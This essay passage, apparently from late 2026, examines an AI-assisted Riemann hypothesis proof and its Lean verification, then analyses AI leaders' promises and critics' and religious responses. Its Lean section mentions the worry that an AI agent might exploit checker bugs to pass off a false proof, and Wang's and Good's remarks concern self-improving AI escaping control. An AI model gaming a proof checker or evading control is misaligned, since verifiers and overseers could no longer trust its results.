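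The date surprised almost everyone. In July, forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, pointed to a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they pointed to 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many users leave old forecasts standing, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude put the chance of a proof at 0.05 per cent and said any estimate above 0.5 per cent would be badly miscalibrated. The mathematician Jonathan Keating had thought he would never see a proof of even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the real parts of the zeros below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI announced a proof of that weaker statement on 6 October. Keating told Hindustan Times that the full result was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

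Some earlier scepticism was correct. In *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, published in Scientific American on 12 August, Howlett correctly reported that Claude had only made progress on a related question. But a reader who took the headline as a guide to what AI could do would have been wrong 100 days later.

The forecasters may also have underestimated mathematicians working without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of some 900 pages that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, called it credible and free of major gaps, though Masullo said it was unfit to submit. If the draft holds up, a person working alone would also have finished before 2035.

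Bettors on a prediction market then raised the odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 within a week. P versus NP asks whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Mowshowitz thought the original odds were too low but the jump was an overreaction.

### What the Lean check certifies

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, the proof language described earlier, rather than an ordinary paper. Other people could check the code without understanding it. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof.

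First, people had to check that the code proved the right theorem. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described that work the year before, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit Claude's proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly, and dozens of people compiled the library and got the same result.

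The second was that every step followed. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs, in several languages, since a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. That precaution mattered more than usual in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs and had found a number in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, as Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche*. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked. He had just written a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted Alpöge's proof too.

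The check gives about as much assurance as anyone can have that a theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge himself warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

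Mathematicians have made quick progress since, often with AI's help. Alpöge said the written proof would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts it at 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with only about 76,000 lines of code and a more readable one with 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical language, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several of its intermediate results still lack readable proofs.

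The proof's main idea is becoming clearer. According to Rubinstein's account, summarised in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the proof constructs objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size. These properties conflict, since a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either zero or at least 1,000 in size, and that conflict eventually produces the exponent 1/2. Two other written versions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and neither had received a complete human review by the start of December. A much shorter derivation by Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, leaves one essential arithmetic bound unproved.

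Human experts have already worked through the quasi-Riemann proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), and Keating found that it combined many ideas people had already toyed with. His first impression of the Riemann proof was that it used something completely different, so understanding it may take longer.

### Capability and outcome in 2026

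The Riemann proof and the radiologists fit the same pattern. AI capabilities have often arrived, sometimes decades late and sometimes years early, but the changes people expected from them have come more slowly. Medicine, business and software give some idea of how wide the gap between capability and change was in 2026.

Medicine has one clear success. The MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women in Sweden, compared ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with a method in which AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. The Lancet published the main result in January 2026. In the two years after screening, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women that the AI-supported method had missed or that had grown since, against 1.76 with ordinary screening. Earlier results showed that the method cut radiologists' reading work by 44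 per cent. The trial did not measure deaths, and its main aim was to show that the new method was no worse. But the method benefited actual patients, ten years after Hinton's remark, and it still relies on radiologists.

AI-designed drugs are at an earlier stage. At the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug with an AI-designed molecule. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs, had been tested in a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. With about 18 patients in each group, this difference is enough to justify a larger trial but not much more. Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib was further along, having succeeded in large final-stage trials in December 2025. Its discoverers used physics simulations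 as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug.

Most companies reported little financial benefit from AI. In a PwC survey of more than 4,000 chief executives, published in January 2026, 56 per cent said that AI had neither raised their revenue nor cut their costs, and 12 per cent said that it had done both. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Both surveys came before the mathematical results of the autumn, and executives may not know how much of a year's profit came from AI.

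Software should be the easiest case, since a finished program can reach its users within minutes. In early 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them 20 per cent faster. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, the returning programmers were about 18 per cent faster with AI. The margin of error was wide, and METR suspected that it had underestimated the gain, because some programmers now refused to do certain tasks without AI.

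Faster programming does not necessarily produce more useful software. In 2025 the analytics company Faros AI examined data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams which used AI heavily completed 98 per cent more code changes, but the time people spent reviewing each change rose by 91 per cent. It found no clear improvement for companies as a whole. Faros sells tools for measuring programmers' work, so it has a clear commercial interest in the finding, but human review is a familiar bottleneck, and mathematicians with a 17-million-line proof to check face it too.

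### From a discovery to a benefit

In late November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence" but know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Those obstacles can take up most of the time between a discovery and its use.

The Riemann proof will change little outside mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the hypothesis has no immediate practical applications. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which was certain to work only if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so Miller's test is now certain to work. But engineers had long since stopped waiting for a proof, because in 2002 three computer scientists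 in India found a fast test that needed no such assumption, and most software uses a random test that is quicker than either and almost never wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute will consider paying its $1 million prize only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and the proof is generally accepted.

After chemists find a promising molecule for a drug, researchers must test it in animals, then for safety in a few people, then for effect in more people, and finally against existing treatments in hundreds or thousands. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Those that succeed still need a regulator's approval, a factory, somebody to pay for them and a doctor who prescribes them. Suppose the whole process takes twelve years, including four to find the molecule. An AI system that found it in an afternoon would cut the process to about eight years.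 It would save more time if it could also predict which drugs will fail, but people can only confirm such predictions by running trials.

Covid-19 vaccines show how far determined people can shorten those later steps. Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator did not authorise it until 18 December, eleven months later, even though governments had paid in advance, companies had run stages side by side, and there were so many infections that trials gave quick answers. So money and rules explain only part of the delay.

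The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that American cities had electric power stations from the early 1880s, but factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. Owners had at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. Productivity rose when they built new factories with a small motor on each machine, which let them arrange the floor to suit the work. If AI is similar, firms that merely add a chatbot to their old procedures will see little effect on their earnings, and we can't infer from the surveys of early 2026 what redesigned firms will achieve.

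The capability may also be narrower than it looks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that skill at mathematics and code does not carry over to work such as planning a wedding. In mathematics, a checker can reject thousands of bad attempts with very little effort, but an oncologist has no such checker.

### How far past predictions are a guide

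The table at the start of this section is a poor sample of AI predictions. People remember Simon's twenty-year forecast because it was very wrong and because he later won a Nobel Prize. They forget dull forecasts that came true, and many hopeful or gloomy guesses were never published. A score based on famous predictions therefore reflects what makes a prediction famous more than how often forecasters are right.

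A complete list of forecasts is better evidence than selected examples. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published one hundred innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. When Richard Albright had experts score the list in 2002, they judged about 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications to be correct, but only half or fewer in other fields. This supports optimism about computing but not about medicine. Forecasts of human-level AI have a worse record. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts that gave a date for it. They found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and that experts' predictions were much like everyone else's.

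A long run of failures can't show that the next attempt will fail. In October 1903, after a prominent attempt at powered flight crashed into a river, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew that December. Failed attempts are good evidence about the methods used, but much weaker evidence about untried ones.

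Amodei's ten-year forecast for cancer and other diseases is easier to test than this history suggests. Human trials and approval commonly take about eight years, so unless they become much faster, most of the drugs that would end these diseases by late 2036 must be in trials by about 2028, and anyone can look up whether they are.

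## Close reading: what AI leaders promise and how the argument runs

Amodei's forecast about disease depends on an argument that is roughly sixty years old. No single writer sets out the whole of it, but most people who expect AI to rescue humanity rely on some version of these steps:

1. People fail to solve their worst problems mainly because they lack intelligence.
2. Machines can supply intelligence in almost unlimited amounts.
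3. Designing machines takes intelligence, so clever machines can design cleverer ones.
4. Every problem that has a solution therefore becomes solvable, including disease, poverty and climate change.

Writers usually assume the first step and argue for the others. But if something else is holding up a cure, such as the time it takes to see whether patients survive, extra intelligence will bring the cure forward only a little.

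### Good and the last invention

The third step comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

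People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso. Gizmodo, for instance, replaced it with an ellipsis, which makes a conditional forecast unconditional. Good had not shown how anyone could meet the condition. The condition is also partly circular, because people would be relying on the machine's own advice about how to control it, which is safe only if the machine is already docile.

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but his premises show only that each machine could improve on the last, not by how much. If every generation were 10 per cent better than the last, ability would double about every seven generations and keep growing. But if the first gain were 10 points and each later gain were half the previous one, the total gain would never exceed 20 points.

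Good (1962) had described the benefits a few years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science, with medicine making "giant strides every month". He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but added that he might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines that were only very good at finding information. The machines would also need to give political and economic advice, because they would have caused unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation. If the advice was sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", people would at last have "an effective deus ex machina", the god who descends at the end of a play to resolve the plot. The joke about boxes counts against the first step of the argument, because even perfect advice has no effect unless people follow it.

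Good saw both promise and danger in intelligent machines. In 1959, in a passage that Stafforini quotes, he wrote that the outcome might be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He opened the "last invention" paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. In 1998, according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

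### OpenAI's "ensure"

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI states that its mission is "to ensure" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Ensure" is the language of an obligation of result, and no company could meet this one alone, because governments, rivals and users will all affect who benefits.

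In the next, weaker sentence, OpenAI says it will "attempt" to build such systems itself, and will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do it. The Charter also contains some real promises, in Searle's sense, about what OpenAI will do. The most specific is to stop competing with and start helping a rival that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept this promise, although OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

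OpenAI must also state its mission in its tax returns, where the wording was at first more modest. Willison (2026) compared the wording year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. In 2016 the goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". OpenAI dropped "most likely to" in the 2021 return, and in the 2022 return it added that AI should benefit humanity "safely". In 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence, which no longer mentions safety and says the mission is "to ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity.

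The Charter had used "ensure" since 2018, while the tax returns still used "most likely". The 2024 edit made the tax returns match the Charter, so it need not mean the company had grown surer of itself. Matching the Charter does not explain why safety disappeared from the tax returns, since the Charter has a whole section on it. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it had planned to achieve the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

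### Andreessen and Altman

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, relying mostly on the first step. His premise, as EconTalk's *Marc Andreessen on Why AI Will Save the World* summarises it, is that being better able to understand and generate knowledge improves outcomes in every human activity. His evidence was research linking higher intelligence in individuals to better results in life, but this doesn't automatically apply to whole societies. A cleverer applicant may beat a rival to a job, but if both become cleverer there is still only one job. A vaccine can benefit everybody, so the premise is more plausible for medicine than for careers.

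Andreessen did not need the third step. He described AI as code that people own and control, and dismissed the idea that it might come to want anything. Despite its title, his essay is closer to techno-utopianism than to a messianic claim, because he expects people with better tools to do the saving.

Andreessen hedged his general claims more than his particular ones. In a line that Shin (2023) quotes, he called AI "quite possibly" the best thing civilisation had ever created. His firm's announcement, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), said only that AI "may" save the world. But he wrote that every child *will* have an infinitely patient AI tutor, without giving a date.

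He also called the development of AI a moral obligation, as the trade site NAB Amplify reported. In a manifesto that October he went further, writing that it is a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back. That accusation is reasonable only if the benefits are close to certain and delay gains nothing. If a year's delay also made a disaster less likely, people would have to compare the lives it might save with the lives that might be lost by waiting, and Andreessen gave no figures for either.

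Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has become less cautious over time. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that AGI "could help us elevate humanity" but would also bring a serious risk of misuse and accidents. In "The Intelligence Age" (2024), he thought superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", or perhaps later, but he predicted without hedging that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would "eventually become commonplace". In "The Gentle Singularity" (2025), he wrote that "the takeoff has started".

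Altman has also put numbers on the argument's second step. In "Three Observations" (2025) he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, ten times the resources raises intelligence by one step, and a hundred times raises it by two. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If training costs fell as quickly, a developer with a fixed budget would gain roughly one step a year, which is steady progress. The explosive part is his third observation, that the social and economic value of each step grows faster than exponentially. He offered no measurements for this, and the company surveys of early 2026 give it little support so far.

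### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, made the most careful case of the group, partly because he wrote at length about what intelligence cannot do. He forecast a "compressed 21st century" in biology during the five to ten years after "powerful AI" exists. By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it might arrive as early as 2026 or much later.

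Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would solve everything almost at once. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a project may be short of something other than intelligence. He listed five such limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
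- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow very quickly. If they grow tenfold every three days, a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by only nine days.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, sometimes for good reasons.
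- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

He expected intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, but never around the last. In a footnote, he applied the same reasoning to Good's intelligence explosion. He thought AI would probably help build better AI, but that this would matter less than people imagine because the other limits would remain.

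Even so, he expected major discoveries in biology to come at least ten times as fast, because a small number of researchers make most of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and because many could have been made years earlier. His example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Some of that delay was due to missing data, a limit he named himself. Researchers first proposed in 2005 that CRISPR was an immune defence, after matching its sequences to viral DNA, which they could do only because others had sequenced those viruses.

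Amodei's answer to slow experiments was to run many at once. Suppose each discovery takes six years and AI can cut this only to four. Running ten times as many projects at once would then produce 15 times as many discoveries a year after the first four years. But a cure that needs three such discoveries in a row would take twelve years, which is outside his window. He believed most discoveries do not depend on one another in this way, and offered his experience as a biologist as evidence.

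He made a better point about clinical trials. They are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Smaller trials would save time on recruitment, but researchers would still have to wait five years to see a side effect that takes that long to appear.

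The essay covers five areas, and Amodei was much less confident about the later ones.

| Area | What he thought possible within 5–10 years of powerful AI | His hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | At least 95 per cent fewer cancer cases and deaths; lifespans of about 150 years | Some rare cancers may persist; existing damage from Alzheimer's may be very hard to reverse |
| Mental health | Cures for most mental illness | Conditions that come from the brain's structure may be harder |
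| Poverty | About half of the health benefits reach the poorest countries; growth of 20 per cent a year as a "dream scenario" | "Success is not guaranteed" |
| Peace and government | Democracies gain a lasting advantage if they cooperate | He saw no strong reason to think that AI favours democracy or peace |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning without paid work | The economy may need a new arrangement that nobody has yet described well |

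He becomes less confident as the problems depend less on inventions and more on what people agree to do. The first step of the argument is weakest for problems that depend on agreement.

Amodei disliked leaders who talk as if they were prophets "leading their people to salvation", and he thought it dangerous to treat technological goals as religious ones. Yet he ended his essay by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" and expected many people who saw it come true to weep. He promised nothing, and described the essay as a picture of what happens if everything goes right.

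His remark to investors in November 2026 repeated the essay's deadline without its conditions. In 2024 he had written that, on an aggressive timetable, the whole list might come true in 7 to 12 years, which means by 2036 at the latest. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 is the same deadline. But he now said cancer would be a relic, without mentioning the rare kinds that might persist, an omission that would matter to a listener who has one of them.

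### Warnings and promises in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long sequel about the dangers. He repeated his old definition of powerful AI, but this time he asked what the country of geniuses might do to everyone else. He wrote, in a passage that Quartz quotes, that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and he doubted that its institutions were mature enough to use it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he meant to jar people but was still optimistic, provided that governments and AI companies were candid. He hedged the bad outcome much as he had hedged the good one, and Semafor summarised his view as being that disaster was plausible but not inevitable.

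Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier work. That seems right about Amodei's beliefs, because his 2024 essay began by saying that most people underestimated both the benefits and the risks, but he had changed the emphasis. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

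In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, he proposed measures to slow AI progress. According to the news agency ANI, these were outside evaluators working inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. He also wrote that AI improving itself "is starting to happen across the industry", a subject he had confined to a footnote two years earlier. The investor video followed two months later, so the promises continued after the warnings.

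Alexandr Wang of Meta followed the steps of the saviour argument but ended with a warning. His post of 22 November, "Superintelligence is arriving", began with OpenAI's o3 model, which did very well on a school mathematics competition in December 2024. By Business Today's account, he held that the hardest problems in that competition demand more raw intellect than everyday engineering or business work. Models still could not do that work well at first, and researchers spent the next two years supplying what was missing, such as specialised knowledge. AI had since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which he considered harder than the hardest problems in almost every other field, so he concluded that it could automate AI research. He found it hard to imagine how people could keep control of a system that improved itself without constraint.

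Wang ranks all intellectual work on a single scale, by how hard it is for people. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for people and trivial for a calculator, but a calculator cannot run a shop. The history he himself gives also shows that a model can do well in a hard examination two years before it is much use for easier work. He may still be right about AI research, where programs can score many of the results automatically.

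Lichtenberg quotes Wang as criticising the "lazy thinking" of people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," Wang wrote. After an angry response, he added that "this path is not inevitable" and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months. His position is close to the rescuer rule, since he wants people to stay in charge even of a system far more capable than they are. It is also an odd position for the head of a laboratory named after superintelligence, and he made no promise about what Meta would refuse to build.

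Elon Musk posted on the same day that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed readers to the Singularity. Mint presents this as a reaction to the general discussion, not a reply to Wang. Musk stated it as a present fact, without hedging, and made no forecast or promise. He didn't define superintelligence, so the claim can't be checked. If the term means being far better than the best humans in nearly every field, Wang's post contradicts Musk's, because Wang still listed obstacles to surpassing people in every field.

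### Promise and doom as advertising

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, think the hopes and fears about AI come from the same movement. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), they group seven schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Some of these aim to enhance human beings or settle space, while longtermism gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both serve to justify building AGI.

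Several critics find the bundle too loose. Ozy Brennan, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that Gebru and Torres treat quite different philosophies as a single movement and take thought experiments out of context. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the label "highly polemical" and said it ignored many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder. The texts give the critics some support, because placing Andreessen and Amodei in the same bundle does rather little to predict what either wrote. Andreessen called people who fear AI an apocalyptic cult, and Amodei deliberately left mind uploading out of his essay.

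Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that these objections don't affect. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated use under stated conditions. A system that is supposed to do everything has no stated use or conditions, so nobody can test it fully. This is a good reason to distrust any general assurance about AGI, whatever its builders believe about eugenics or space.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power". In his view, forecasts of AGI in 5 to 20 years place it close enough to justify huge investments now and far enough away to postpone accountability. Talk of inevitability also discourages people from asking whether anyone should build it. Meanwhile, he argues, governments neglect people whom existing systems harm, such as warehouse workers under constant automated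 supervision and moderators who view violent images to train filters.

Past forecasts support part of this, since they have often put human-level AI about twenty years away. Amodei also wrote in 2024 that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", which is the attitude O'Sullivan describes. But Musk says superintelligence is already here, rather than a convenient distance away, and Wang rejects inevitability outright. One of O'Sullivan's examples of regulators chasing future risks, a 2023 American executive order, had been out of force since Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

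Critics also say that warnings advertise AI as effectively as promises do. An article in Prospect, prompted by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, argues that enthusiasts and "doomers" both end up proclaiming the technology's awesome power. It quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, warning that building regulations around "a future fantasy" means losing sight of where power really lies. Quartz likewise read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

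Others think the warnings are sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha considered the common suspicion that Amodei was protecting his market position and wrote, "I don't buy it." Coxon said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He resigned over the danger, which is better evidence of sincerity than anything he wrote. Geoffrey Hinton likewise left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

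Close reading cannot settle this dispute. It can show that "most likely to" dropped out of a tax return, or that later writers cut a condition Good had attached, but an honest believer and a salesman could have written the same sentence. Evidence of sincerity does not answer the charge about advertising either, because a sincere warning can also attract investors. That charge is about how audiences respond, and Amodei's phrasing cannot show what his investors took from it.

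Amodei anticipated some of this criticism in 2024. He wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits partly because company leaders who talk about them can sound like propagandists, and because it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting your own investments. He decided to write about the benefits anyway because he thought people need something to fight for, in addition to fear.

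Being specific does help readers choose, because it shows them what they might object to. Someone who wants an end to cancer may dislike other parts of Amodei's vision, such as screening embryos for mental illness or a coalition of democracies that uses AI to gain military superiority. But he gave no probability that everything would go right, and without one a voter can't weigh those benefits against the risks he described in January.

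## Religious and philosophical arguments against expecting a saviour

Some critics of the saviour narrative say people should not wait for a rescuer, because of what the waiting does to them and the power it gives to whoever claims the role. A correct forecast doesn't answer either objection, so these critics would still object if Amodei turned out to be right and cancer were gone by 2036.

Among these critics, Pope Leo XIV, two Vatican offices, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick and an essayist on the website LessWrong wrote about AI. In the books relevant here, Karl Popper, Hans Jonas and Jacques Derrida were arguing about politics, above all about Marx, rather than AI. Applying their arguments to Amodei or Altman therefore goes further than they did.

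### Leo XIV on human limits

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical (a letter of papal teaching) of May 2026, spends one of its five chapters on AI and on two schools of thought behind the hopes for it. Transhumanists want technology to enhance human beings, while the more radical posthumanists expect humanity to pass into a new stage of evolution. Leo accepts technology that serves people but rejects any outlook that offers a purely technical "salvation".

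Four of his arguments bear on the saviour narrative. He writes as a pastor, so the premises in the table are a reconstruction.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Does it need faith? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | Salvation means sharing in God's life; an infinite gap separates that life from everything created; AI is a created thing | AI cannot save anyone | Yes, entirely |
| Limits | People learn compassion and wisdom partly through illness, loss and failure; abolishing every limit would abolish those occasions | People should not try to abolish every limit | No |
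| Worth | Those who see human beings as something to perfect or surpass more easily count some lives as less worthy; transhumanists see them that way | Transhumanism makes it easier to sacrifice the weak | No, though Leo's reason for valuing every life is religious |
| Power | Technical power can grow while people use it no better | Technical progress does not guarantee human progress | No |

Only one of the four arguments is purely theological. This fits a remark in the National Catholic Register's *Magnifica Humanitas* that John Paul II began with Christ, whereas Leo begins with humanity and its task. Leo describes that task as dignity, justice and fraternity, terms that non-Christians also use.

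The argument from grace is valid, but it uses "salvation" in a sense Amodei does not. A Catholic can accept all its premises and still expect AI to cure the woman's cancer. The argument does count against Kurzweil's hope of living for ever as software, if he means it as a substitute for heaven.

An atheist could accept the argument from limits. Leo writes that eliminating suffering entirely would also extinguish love and desire, and he has a point, because anyone who loves a person can lose that person. But this is an objection only to eliminating all suffering. A world without Alzheimer's would still contain plenty of grief, and Leo himself says it is right to relieve suffering. He has no test for telling limits that help people mature from those that only kill them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made fun of this gap in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005), in which a dragon eats thousands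 of people a day and respected thinkers explain that this is good for humanity, until engineers build a missile and kill it. So the argument works against the few who want to abolish all suffering, such as the transhumanist David Pearce, but hardly at all against those who want to cure particular diseases.

The argument about worth depends on a causal claim, for which Leo gives no data. The history of eugenics offers some support. Eugenicists in the twentieth century wanted to improve the species, and American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws they inspired. But ordinary medicine also treats weakness as something to correct, and doctors who fit hearing aids do not usually come to despise deaf people. People's legal rights against those who want to improve them may matter more than whether anyone has that aim.

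The argument from power is the soundest, partly because its conclusion is modest. Leo illustrates it with two biblical building projects. The builders of Babel wanted a tower that would guarantee their own stability and power. Nehemiah inspected the ruined walls of Jerusalem and assigned each family a section to rebuild. Leo stresses that the city's recovery was not one man's doing, but it still needed Nehemiah to get the Persian king's permission and organise the families. The story therefore allows for an exceptionally capable helper, provided that everyone else keeps a share in the work and the decisions, which is close to the rescuer rule. Leo applies the same reasoning to efforts to give AI good values, holding that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral.

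### Idols and the Euthyphro question

The encyclical had a forerunner in the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved. The note argues that putting a human artefact in God's place is idolatry, and that some people are drifting into it by turning to AI for the meaning that only God can give. This argument assumes belief in God, but the note adds a reason that an unbeliever can share. People design AI, train it on human writing and keep it running, and it makes mistakes, so those who worship it are worshipping other people's work.

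Uyar's *ASI as the New God* (2024) gives a secular version of the worry, predicting that people will come to treat a superintelligence as infallible. Nobody checks a calculator's multiplication, and Uyar thinks the same trust could spread to government. He imagines a system that has ended a world war and then lists 100 people who must die for the sake of future generations. The public would be tempted to agree because of the system's record. But ending a war shows skill at predicting and managing events, which doesn't settle whether anyone may kill those 100 people. Uyar's forecast of the public's reaction is a guess, though Wiener's gadget worshippers already behaved somewhat like this.

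Some enthusiasts invite the comparison with God. A founder of AGI House, where software developers live together and look forward to AGI, told the New York Times that AI was "something analogous to the Second Coming". In the Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, Kaebnick answers him with a puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Are things good because God chooses them, or does God choose them because they are good? Many believers reject the choice, since they hold that God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say that about AI:

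1. A thing does not become good because an AI system chose it.
2. An AI system could choose something bad.
3. So people need a standard of goodness that does not come from the system, and they should judge and regulate its choices by that standard.

None of this requires faith, and it holds against the founder's view even if he is right about AI's power. But it does not rule out ever deferring to a machine. Goodness does not depend on an oncologist's opinion either, but the woman with cancer sensibly trusts hers because the doctor has training and a record, and there is somebody to complain to. Deferring to a machine requires similar grounds, which power alone does not provide.

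### Cannon's three postures

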